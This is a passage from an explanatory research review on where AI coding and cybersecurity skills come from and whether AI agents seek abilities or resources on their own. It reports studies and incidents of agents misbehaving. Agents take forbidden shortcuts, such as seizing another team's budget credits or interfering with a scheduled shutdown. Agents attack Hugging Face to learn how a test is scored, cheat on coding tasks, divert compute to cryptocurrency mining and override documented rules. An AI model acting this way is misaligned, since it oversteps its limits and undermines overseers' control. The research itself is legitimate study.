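A direct test is to keep code out of the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie* by training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Text from that time contains plenty of mathematics, recipes and legal argument, but no computer programs. They then showed the model a few Python functions and asked it to solve problems from HumanEval, with 100 attempts at each.

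The model did far worse than a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text. Every correct program it wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In its best-known success, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the model was still far from being able to program.

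Poor text might explain part of the gap, because software transcribed the old pages from scans and transcription errors slow learning considerably. However, the old model did about as well as its twin on basic tests of language and numeracy. Some later text also got through the filter, since the model could state a few facts about the Second World War. Any code that got through with it should have improved the model's Python.

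Performance on the task improves slowly with model size, so a much larger model might learn more from a few examples. At this scale, though, training on general text and then giving the model a few examples is much less effective than training it on code.

They may still be good preparation for learning it. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer called ricdomolm trained the old model on 100,000 records of an agent fixing software. It then solved about 20 of 446 real repair tasks (4.48%), while its modern twin, given the same extra training, solved about 26 (5.75%). Having already been trained on the web therefore helped the twin solve only about six more tasks. Both scores are very low, and the gap might widen with more training, but the result resembles the earlier experiments in which general training replaced most of the specific practice a model needed for chess.

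Other kinds of missing material may be harder to make up. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did equally well on unrelated tasks but lacked the biological knowledge, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material did not readily restore it. The amount of extra training may explain part of the difference from programming. But programming also relies on skills that other text can teach, such as following instructions in order, whereas unrelated text does not teach the properties of a virus.

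## How much of the progress in coding was trained on purpose?

Most of the recent progress in coding was probably trained on purpose, although no company has published figures that show how much. AI companies build and buy large numbers of programming tasks and reward their models for solving them. Training on mathematics or conversation can also raise a model's coding scores, as it did in the experiments in the previous section, but the companies haven't relied on that.

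### Why developers chose coding

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them, for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Many of them sell training tasks, so they had some incentive to describe the market as large. They agreed that mathematics and coding tasks came first, and one said these are still the most plentiful. Barber and Denain trace this wave of training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check.

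A typical coding task starts with a copy of a real software project, taken when some of its tests were failing. The model reads the files, edits them and runs commands. When it finishes, a program runs the tests and gives a reward if they pass.

People have written many software projects, often with tests and a record of every change, so developers can use the same material both as text for pre-training and as tasks for reinforcement learning. Coding tasks are also relatively cheap to set up. By comparison, an imitation website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of the messaging program Slack at around $300,000.

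Automatic tests are a second attraction, because nobody has to judge each attempt by hand. But many solutions can pass the same tests, and some are much better designed than others. Models also cheat, for example by looking up a later version of the project that already contains the bug fix.

Data and tests can't be the whole explanation, since mathematics has plenty of both. Yet one interviewee thought that mathematics training might be shrinking, while coding remains a major source of demand. This is probably because more customers pay for software. One start-up founder said that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in training on office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets. Office work is harder to simulate than mathematics, but businesses will pay for it.

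Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, suggests how much these customers matter. It presents coding and office work as the new model's main strengths, and many of the customers it quotes make programming tools.

Another founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities. If so, developers may prefer to train models on coding partly to improve their other abilities too.

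The last reason is that AI research involves a lot of programming, so a model that codes well can help its developer build the next one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought that this less than doubled the pace of its overall progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

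That is a good reason to train coding, but it doesn't prove that companies train it for that reason. There is some indirect evidence that they do. Barber and Denain report that AI companies build some training environments themselves because they already have experts in fields such as AI research. The company Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments that include research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible.

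### What the companies spend

Interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 if it is very complex. Using a task in training adds about $2,400 in computing costs, according to an estimate by the company Mechanize.

Estimates of total spending are much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 to 5 million tasks. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use suppliers at only tens of millions of dollars a year.

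Both figures could be right, because one describes a plan for all environments and the other is an estimate of payments to some outside suppliers. But neither separates coding from other work, so we can't calculate from them how much companies spend on coding. We also can't infer how much of the progress came from this spending, since a model may learn more from a few well-chosen tasks than from thousands of poor ones.

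### An instrumental goal of the companies

The argument for instrumental convergence applies well to AI companies. A company that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to sell advertising both have reason to want a model that programs well, because it earns money and speeds up research, which helps with either aim. We should therefore expect companies with different aims to train their models to code.

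None of this requires the model to want anything, just as a haulage firm can want faster lorries so that it can deliver more goods without the lorries wanting to be fast.

If coding is a goal only for the companies, progress should slow when they lose interest in it, except for gains that transfer from other training. If models sought abilities themselves, they might also improve at skills that no developer cared about. We would expect benchmark scores to rise in either case, so rising scores don't help much in deciding between the two.

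Drexler (2019) developed an account of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, before language models could program. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI could improve very rapidly without the kind of agent Omohundro had imagined, one that rewrites itself because doing so serves its goals.

AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. Each improvement gives them better tools for making the next, and the process speeds up as they automate more of it. In Drexler's words, recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". It doesn't need a self-transforming agent, though it may produce agents.

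In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler predicted that developers would "pounce on" advances in learning techniques and build them into more and more services. In this picture, the developers are the ones who want improvement.

Drexler also points out that an AI system can perform well without learning as it works. A human programmer usually learns on the job, but a released AI system can be fixed software. Its developers can collect the experience of many copies, train an improved version centrally, test it and then release it. A copy that modified itself would normally have only its own experience to learn from. Drexler therefore thinks that, for many uses, self-modification is a worse way to improve a system than central training.

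Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Drexler uses this to argue against the idea that intelligent systems in general will seek more ability. If any goal is possible, a very intelligent system can have a limited one, such as translating a document by noon, and stopping to improve its own mind would make it worse at that job. Convergent goals are associated with final goals that are open-ended and concern the indefinite future. Drexler thinks it natural for human organisations, and for AI agents that use such services, to pursue convergent goals vigorously.

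The weakest part of the account is the claim that people would gain little from building agents with open-ended goals. Someone who wants to get rich might well prefer an unsupervised agent that looks for ways to make money over services that wait for instructions. If enough people want such agents, developers will supply them, and the original argument about agents applies again.

Anthropic's description of how it built Mythos Preview fits Drexler's account fairly well. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. It shared more detail with external reviewers, but not with the public.

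Companies now sell general models that can translate, prove theorems and hack computers. Drexler expected such services to run on largely separate systems, or at least thought that developers could easily build them that way. If training a model to write software also makes it good at breaking into computers, its developers will get abilities that they never chose. People dispute whether this has already happened with Mythos Preview.

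### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to hack?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An exploit is a method of using a flaw, for example to take control of a program. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

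They wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at repairing flaws.

An AI researcher outside Anthropic suspected that the company had in fact rewarded the model for successful attacks during reinforcement learning. The researcher had no inside information and called the idea highly speculative, but gave several reasons. A sudden jump in one skill usually follows training aimed at that skill. Cybersecurity suits this training unusually well because checking an attack is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the systems for training coding agents, and it had experience building cybersecurity tasks for its safety tests. The model had also improved most in cybersecurity, next most in software engineering, and less in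 most other areas.

Independent tests leave little doubt that the model was a large advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

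Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploiting flaws but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding them. Partners using the model reported many more flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

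General improvement could produce a jump concentrated in exploitation, even though such a jump seems to support the researcher's suspicion. Suppose that finding a flaw takes two difficult steps and exploiting it takes ten, and that a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 60% to 95%. Its success rate would rise from 36% to 90% at finding flaws and from 0.6% to 60% at exploiting them. The second increase would look like a new skill, although the model had only become more reliable at each step.

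Mythos Preview also seems to have been an unusually large step in general capability. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic found that its models' rate of improvement had increased by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it divided the trend. The error bars were large, but such a jump would probably raise cybersecurity skills too.

In its statement, Anthropic denies only that developers chose these skills as a target. The model had almost certainly still read about security flaws during pre-training. It is also unclear what counts as explicit training. If some of the coding tasks involved repairing security flaws, they could count as either ordinary software engineering or cybersecurity training. The system card doesn't resolve this, because it describes the training only as a "proprietary mix" of data followed by substantial post-training.

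### What happened when Anthropic avoided the training

Later models provide better evidence. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cybersecurity skills while training Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says it deliberately avoided training the next two models in that line, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cybersecurity tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both Opus models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

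| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate cybersecurity training | Avoided | Avoided | Not stated |
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

The comparison between the two Opus models is the most informative because Anthropic had the same policy for both. Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an early version of Opus 5 completed the 32-step attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. So a model can apparently become very good at hacking without training aimed at it, which makes Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview more believable.

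Opus 5 might still have learned some of this less directly. Its training data ran to May 2026, a month after Anthropic publicly described several of Mythos Preview's discoveries. The data also included material generated by other models. If any of that material came from a model with cybersecurity training, Opus 5 could have learned some of the skill from it.

Mythos 5's large lead in exploitation is harder to interpret because Anthropic hasn't said whether the model practiced exploiting flaws in training. The lead could come from deliberate training, or Mythos 5 could be the stronger model for this kind of work. A fairly natural reading is that general training is enough to find flaws, while the best results in exploiting them need practice, but the scores can't confirm this.

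### How to settle the question

Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by disclosing how many of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning tasks rewarded finding or exploiting a security flaw. It would need to state whether tasks that rewarded repairing a flaw were counted. Scores from copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training would also help. If the skill had already risen sharply before the first cybersecurity task, those tasks couldn't have caused that rise. A company that considered these details too sensitive to publish could show them to outside reviewers, as Anthropic did with its research advances.

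An experiment would give a more exact answer. Developers could take three copies of one partly trained model and leave the first unchanged. They would train the second on ordinary coding tasks and the third on the same number of tasks, including some in cybersecurity, with the same amount of computing power for each. They would then test all three copies on cybersecurity problems that were not in their training data.

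Suppose the first copy scores 10%, the second 50% and the third 70%. Ordinary coding would then account for a gain of 40 percentage points, and including cybersecurity tasks would add 20. Developers should repeat the runs, since results vary by chance, and choose a test hard enough that the third copy can outscore the second. They could start with small models and tasks that involve only finding and repairing flaws, to avoid creating a dangerous system. But the results might not hold for large models, because small models may solve too few of the tasks to learn from them.

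## Do current models try to become more capable on their own?

Current agents sometimes go after information, money or computing power that nobody told them to get, mostly when they can't finish a task otherwise. There is little evidence that they also seek new abilities, partly because few researchers have tested for it.

Improvement alone does not show that a system sought an ability. The system must also have acquired the ability without being told to, spent time or another resource on acquiring it, and expected it to help with its task. The last condition is the hardest to establish. A model may write programs simply because training reinforced the habit, as in the ZeroTIR experiments, without considering whether a program would help.

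One way to find out is to vary how useful the ability is. Suppose an agent has 100 problems to solve, and its working folder contains the manual for a software library. In some runs, the library would help it solve every problem faster. In others, the library would clearly be no use, or the agent would have only one problem left. If the agent studied the manual mainly in the first kind of run, it probably did so because it expected the skill to help.

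### When should an agent want a new ability?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions that an AI has to meet before it would seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. With small changes, the same conditions apply to an AI seeking new abilities.

To meet the agency conditions, a system must make plans, act on them and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also think of becoming more capable as an option, since an agent that never considers looking for a better tool won't look for one, however useful the tool would be.

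The motivation conditions are that the system cares about results, and that it does so over a period long enough to acquire what it seeks and then use it. Extra computing power might help with a coding task, for example, but not if the task is due in ten minutes. The break-even calculation for learning to program likewise depends on whether the agent will have enough time to learn the skill and then use it.

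The incentive conditions are met when seeking power looks better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. She might still not try, because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong or is afraid of getting caught.

Learning a skill usually breaks no rules, and an agent that fails to learn it loses only time. Whether it should try therefore depends mostly on how well it could do without the skill. Suppose an agent could study a manual before attempting a hard problem. It has a 60% chance of understanding the manual, in which case it would solve the problem 90% of the time. If it doesn't understand the manual, it will run out of time and fail. Studying gives it a 54% chance of success, so it should study only if its chance without the manual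 is lower than that.

Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions, but he is much less sure that AIs will meet the incentive conditions. If he is right, the best place to look for ability-seeking is in tasks that agents can't do with the means they already have.

### Looking for a better tool

Most tests of tool use either hand the model a tool or tell it to make one. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, instead tested whether models would look for one unprompted. They gave models long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. The instructions said only that the tools existed and that the model could call them. A model could do the division itself or try the tools, one of which counted as giving the right answer. (In fact every tool returned "no result". The researchers treated each tool in turn as the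 right one and worked out how often the model would have found it.)

| Qwen3.5 model | Found the tool without a hint | Found the tool when told that one would work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 29% | 42% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 28% |
| 9 billion | 5% | 24% |
| 27 billion | 2% | 60% |

Without a hint, the larger models searched less, apparently because they needed a tool less. The smallest model solved 35 of 180 problems without one, and the largest solved 157. This is roughly what we would expect from the incentive conditions.

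But Qwen3 32B, a model from an earlier generation, found the right tool only 6% of the time, even though it solved none of its 180 problems by hand and so had good reason to search. When the instructions said that one of the tools would work, it found the right one 85% of the time, so it was able to search. Without that hint, perhaps it never considered searching, or wrongly expected to be able to do the division by hand. The hint also made searching more attractive by confirming that there was a useful tool to find.

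These models were much smaller than today's best, and the researchers had turned off the reasoning that the two newer generations can do before answering. In a second experiment, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested Claude models in a game where the player opens locked doors, either by searching for keys at random or by building a machine that supplies them. Larger models generally won more games, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Searching at random can be quicker, depending on the number of doors and parts, so not building the machine wasn't necessarily a mistake.

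*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests how well agents choose which reusable tools to make. Each agent faced 60 problems of eight types and could write at most three reusable scripts. Three types came up often and five came up rarely, so a sensible agent would wait until a type had come up again before writing a script for it. Four frontier models did this fairly well in an equivalent game about coloured balls, where only 4–28% of their choices were colours they were seeing for the first time. But when they had to write working scripts, 88–100% of the scripts were for a type they were seeing for the first time.

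These agents readily made tools once the instructions offered the option, but they hardly considered how often they would use the tools. An agent that sought abilities for their future usefulness would need to consider this.

Agents also pass up useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of its attempts at a set of everyday computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but it ran the command in only 0.5% of attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and used or opened it in 37–50%.

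Some of this restraint could be honesty, because using a file called "solution" looks like cheating. But when gpt-oss-120b reasoned more, it used the solutions on Terminal-Bench in 37% of runs instead of 11%, which suggests that inattention was at least part of the reason it often didn't use them.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents, and all of them took in data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 7% to 52%. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take in more. These rates don't show that the agents wanted the extra information, because an agent can take it in just by opening a larger file than it needs.

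Models also don't clearly try to improve themselves when they have no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six frontier models a total of 18 times without a task. They started projects, investigated their own thinking or developed theories about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, which looks more like a habit of that model than a goal they all share. Investigating its own thinking could help an agent improve, but these agents had no task that improvement would help them do.

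### Breaking the rules to finish a task

Researchers have tested much more for two other convergent goals, acquiring resources and self-preservation. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) presents seven workplace tasks for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Each task has an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, for a total of 168 runs per model.

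The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Google's two models took it most often, Gemini 3 Flash in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. The rate also varied greatly between versions of the task.

| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 of 210 |
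| The same, with critical stakes | 4 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 of 210 |

Blocking the approved route raised the rate at which models took shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. When a permitted shortcut did nothing for the task, the models almost never took it. This suggests that they took shortcuts partly because they were useful, and a test of ability-seeking needs the same kind of comparison. Raising the stakes made no difference, perhaps because the approved route still worked and the models didn't need a shortcut.

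Most models that took a shortcut had tried the approved route first. In one task, both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were still 500 credits short after doing everything the rules allowed. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The tendency also seems fairly easy to discourage. In a small follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18.

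None of the seven shortcuts makes an agent better at anything. The two that come closest are running a job under an account with more access to computing power and keeping hidden notes for future sessions. These belong to a group of four tasks that produced only 13 of the 86 cases. The tasks are also short, so an agent would have little time to benefit from a new ability.

### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the tendency?

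Reinforcement learning trains a model to achieve results, so it might make instrumental behaviour more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took 16 copies of the model, which its developers had released from different points in its training, and gave each the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval test (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

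The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 38.2% after DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. It peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of RLVR and fell to 11.8% by the end.

Much of the early rise therefore came before RLVR began. During RLVR, the number of prompts that drew instrumental answers rose from 29 to a peak of 35 at step 200, then fell to 9. The rise of six prompts could easily be chance, especially since the peak is the highest of 14 measurements. The later fall of 26 is less likely to be chance.

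For the overall drop from 25.0% to 11.8%, the paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 from two statistical tests, but its main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if training had no effect. As a rough check, the paper's counts show that 13 prompts stopped drawing instrumental answers between the two copies and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 13 or more of the 16 changes would be away from instrumental answers about 1.1% of the time. The drop is therefore unlikely to be chance, whichever p-values are correct.

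The meaning of the drop is less clear. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped every response at 1,024 tokens. If training made the model's reasoning longer, some later responses may have been cut off before they reached a decision about what to do. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but it belongs to the same family, and the researchers tested only two copies of it.

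The models also only described what they would do, and some prompts lead them towards a suspicious answer. One prompt tells the model that it is organising a climate conference and asks for its plans for dealing with sceptics, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

InstrumentalEval covers avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. It doesn't cover learning or self-improvement, which is a common gap. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) lists self-improvement among the instrumental goals that researchers discuss, but describes the empirical evidence for instrumental goals in general as limited.

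RLVR might also affect ability-seeking differently from other instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR gives models little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, because neither helps much with a mathematics problem. A better method of calculation does help, so RLVR could make a model more inclined to look for useful methods and less inclined to do the things that InstrumentalEval measures.

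### Two incidents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

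Many of the agents had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked together and achieved things none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

This incident is better evidence of instrumental information-seeking than any of the experiments. Nobody told the agents to study how the test was scored, but they put a lot of effort into it, and in their written reasoning they connected that effort to passing the test. As in *Instrumental Choices*, the agents often had no legitimate way to succeed. But knowing how one test is scored helps with little else, so the incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to become more capable in general.

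*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on training its model ROME, describes an agent that diverted computing power from training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to, and its task didn't require it. The report calls such behaviour an instrumental side effect, but doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. The agent might have been seeking resources, or it might have been trying out commands it had learned from its training text. Telling these apart would require knowing whether the agent had any plan for the proceeds.

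### Agents that people told to improve themselves

Many systems make themselves more capable, but people built them to do so. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines to I. J. Good, who in 1966 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more capable successors. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Language models have made self-improving systems much more practical because a model can propose a change without first proving that it will help.

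In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent with the open-ended goal of improving itself rewrote the software around its model but not the model's parameters. Its score rose from 65.2% to 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 53.3% to 56.7% on the 2026 AIME competition, or one more problem out of 30. But its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. Another agent, with the goal of improving its knowledge, reached 88.0% on SimpleQA but fell to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. So even an agent that tries to become more capable may gain one ability at the expense of another.

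Agents like these can still choose their own means. The agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) revised its own software without outside practice tasks, building reusable tools and fixing faults in how it used them. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that agents rewriting their own code found ways to improve the improvement process itself, without being instructed to. Selection may partly explain this result, because the system kept an archive of different versions and scored them.

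People had given these agents the goal of improving themselves. Building tools was arguably a sub-goal, since tools help with self-improvement. But the experiments can't show that an agent with some other goal, such as solving mathematics problems, would try to improve itself in order to achieve that goal.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that different models would improve themselves in the same way. Researchers let several models edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. They told some to improve the prompt and others to increase their own reported well-being. Behavior generally depended more on the model than on the instruction. For example, a Claude model told to improve usually behaved more like a Claude model told to pursue well-being than like an OpenAI model told to improve.

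Liu and van der Schaar (2025) found in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that self-improving agents mostly relied on fixed routines designed by people. They argue that agents will need to assess their own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and judge whether the learning worked. Building such agents would remove one of the main obstacles to agents seeking new abilities, because an agent that can recognise which skill it lacks and knows how to acquire it could do so whenever the skill would help with a task.

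## Can a capability failure be told apart from an alignment failure?

In a simple game, researchers can often tell whether an agent lacked the skill to do what they wanted or was skilfully doing something else. This is harder with language models. Watching a system is never quite enough to tell the two failures apart, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goal and skill.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent at DeepMind that failed in both ways. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed each time. During training, a bot that knew the order moved around the same world, and the agent learned to follow it.

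When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always went in a wrong order, the agent moved as skilfully as ever and followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored much lower than an agent that did nothing, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

### Two axes instead of one

Robustness is how well a system works in situations unlike its training. Researchers usually treat it as a single quantity, such as the drop in the system's score. In 2019, Vladimir Mikulik proposed splitting it into two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Turning the agent's view upside down damaged its capabilities. Changing the bot left its capabilities intact but exposed an aim the agent's designers hadn't intended.

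On this picture, robust skills are good only if the system also keeps the right aim in new situations. Otherwise, designers might prefer it to become completely confused. However, nobody can measure each axis as easily and clearly as a drop in score.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, and attackers can exploit them, but the system isn't systematically working against what people want.

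Christiano accepted that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. For example, a system might predict what a company's managers want, then search every possible plan for the one that best fits the prediction. If it predicts that they want fewer complaints, when they want happier customers, it may choose to remove the complaints form. Poor prediction has then led the system to pursue the wrong aim competently.

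### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest early demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, with 10 points for reaching it and none for anything else. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

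The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level, often past the coin. The reward was correct throughout training, but going right had earned it as reliably as going to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of the level without the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they weren't ignoring it entirely.

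It is also hard to say exactly what the agents had learned to aim at. They might have been trying to go right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, and kept going right.

But the agent also contained a "critic", a network that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them. So even in this simple agent, two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

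Salib's example of the key-collecting agent comes from the same paper. Training reinforced collecting keys as a means of opening chests, and the agent then treated collecting keys much like a final goal.

The paper also offers a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path on that explanation, averaged over possible goals. The other is that it was responding to what it saw by fixed rules, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over possible rules. The agent's failure is goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and, on average,

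p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

On a 20-by-20 grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that headed to the goal's old position, and 6.7% to paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers had constructed these paths as clear examples, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. It first confirms that its agents do well on levels where the same behaviour serves both the intended goal and the suspected one. It then scores the agents by the suspected goal on levels where the two goals conflict. High scores on both tests suggest that an agent is competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

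Poor skill can hide a wrong aim for a while. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster made sense whether it was learning to harvest sustainably or to cut down as many trees as possible. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

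### Wrong aims in language models

Shah and colleagues also found a harmless example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" After the user answered, it correctly gave 8. It could do the sum, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

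A more worrying case is emergent misalignment, which *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses alongside goal misgeneralisation. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make it misaligned on many others. Unlike in CoinRun, the training itself can demonstrate bad behaviour, so the surprise is how far that behaviour spreads.

An alignment failure can also come from a faulty reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

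Researchers now score some agents on both capability and alignment. *No More, No Less* (2026) plants extra instructions where command-line agents will find them, some useful for the user's task and others unrelated to it. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment score was close to its capability score. Many agents completed the task but also did things the user hadn't requested. The researchers could score capability and alignment separately because they had decided in advance which instructions an agent should follow.

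Ordinary failures are harder to classify. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examines 100 failed attempts by twelve models at tasks where the agents had to work out the real requirements from evidence. In 24 of them, the agent's behaviour collapsed, and it issued malformed commands, for example, or repeatedly submitted identical work. These look like capability failures. In another 25, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it across submissions, which looks more like pursuing the wrong aim.

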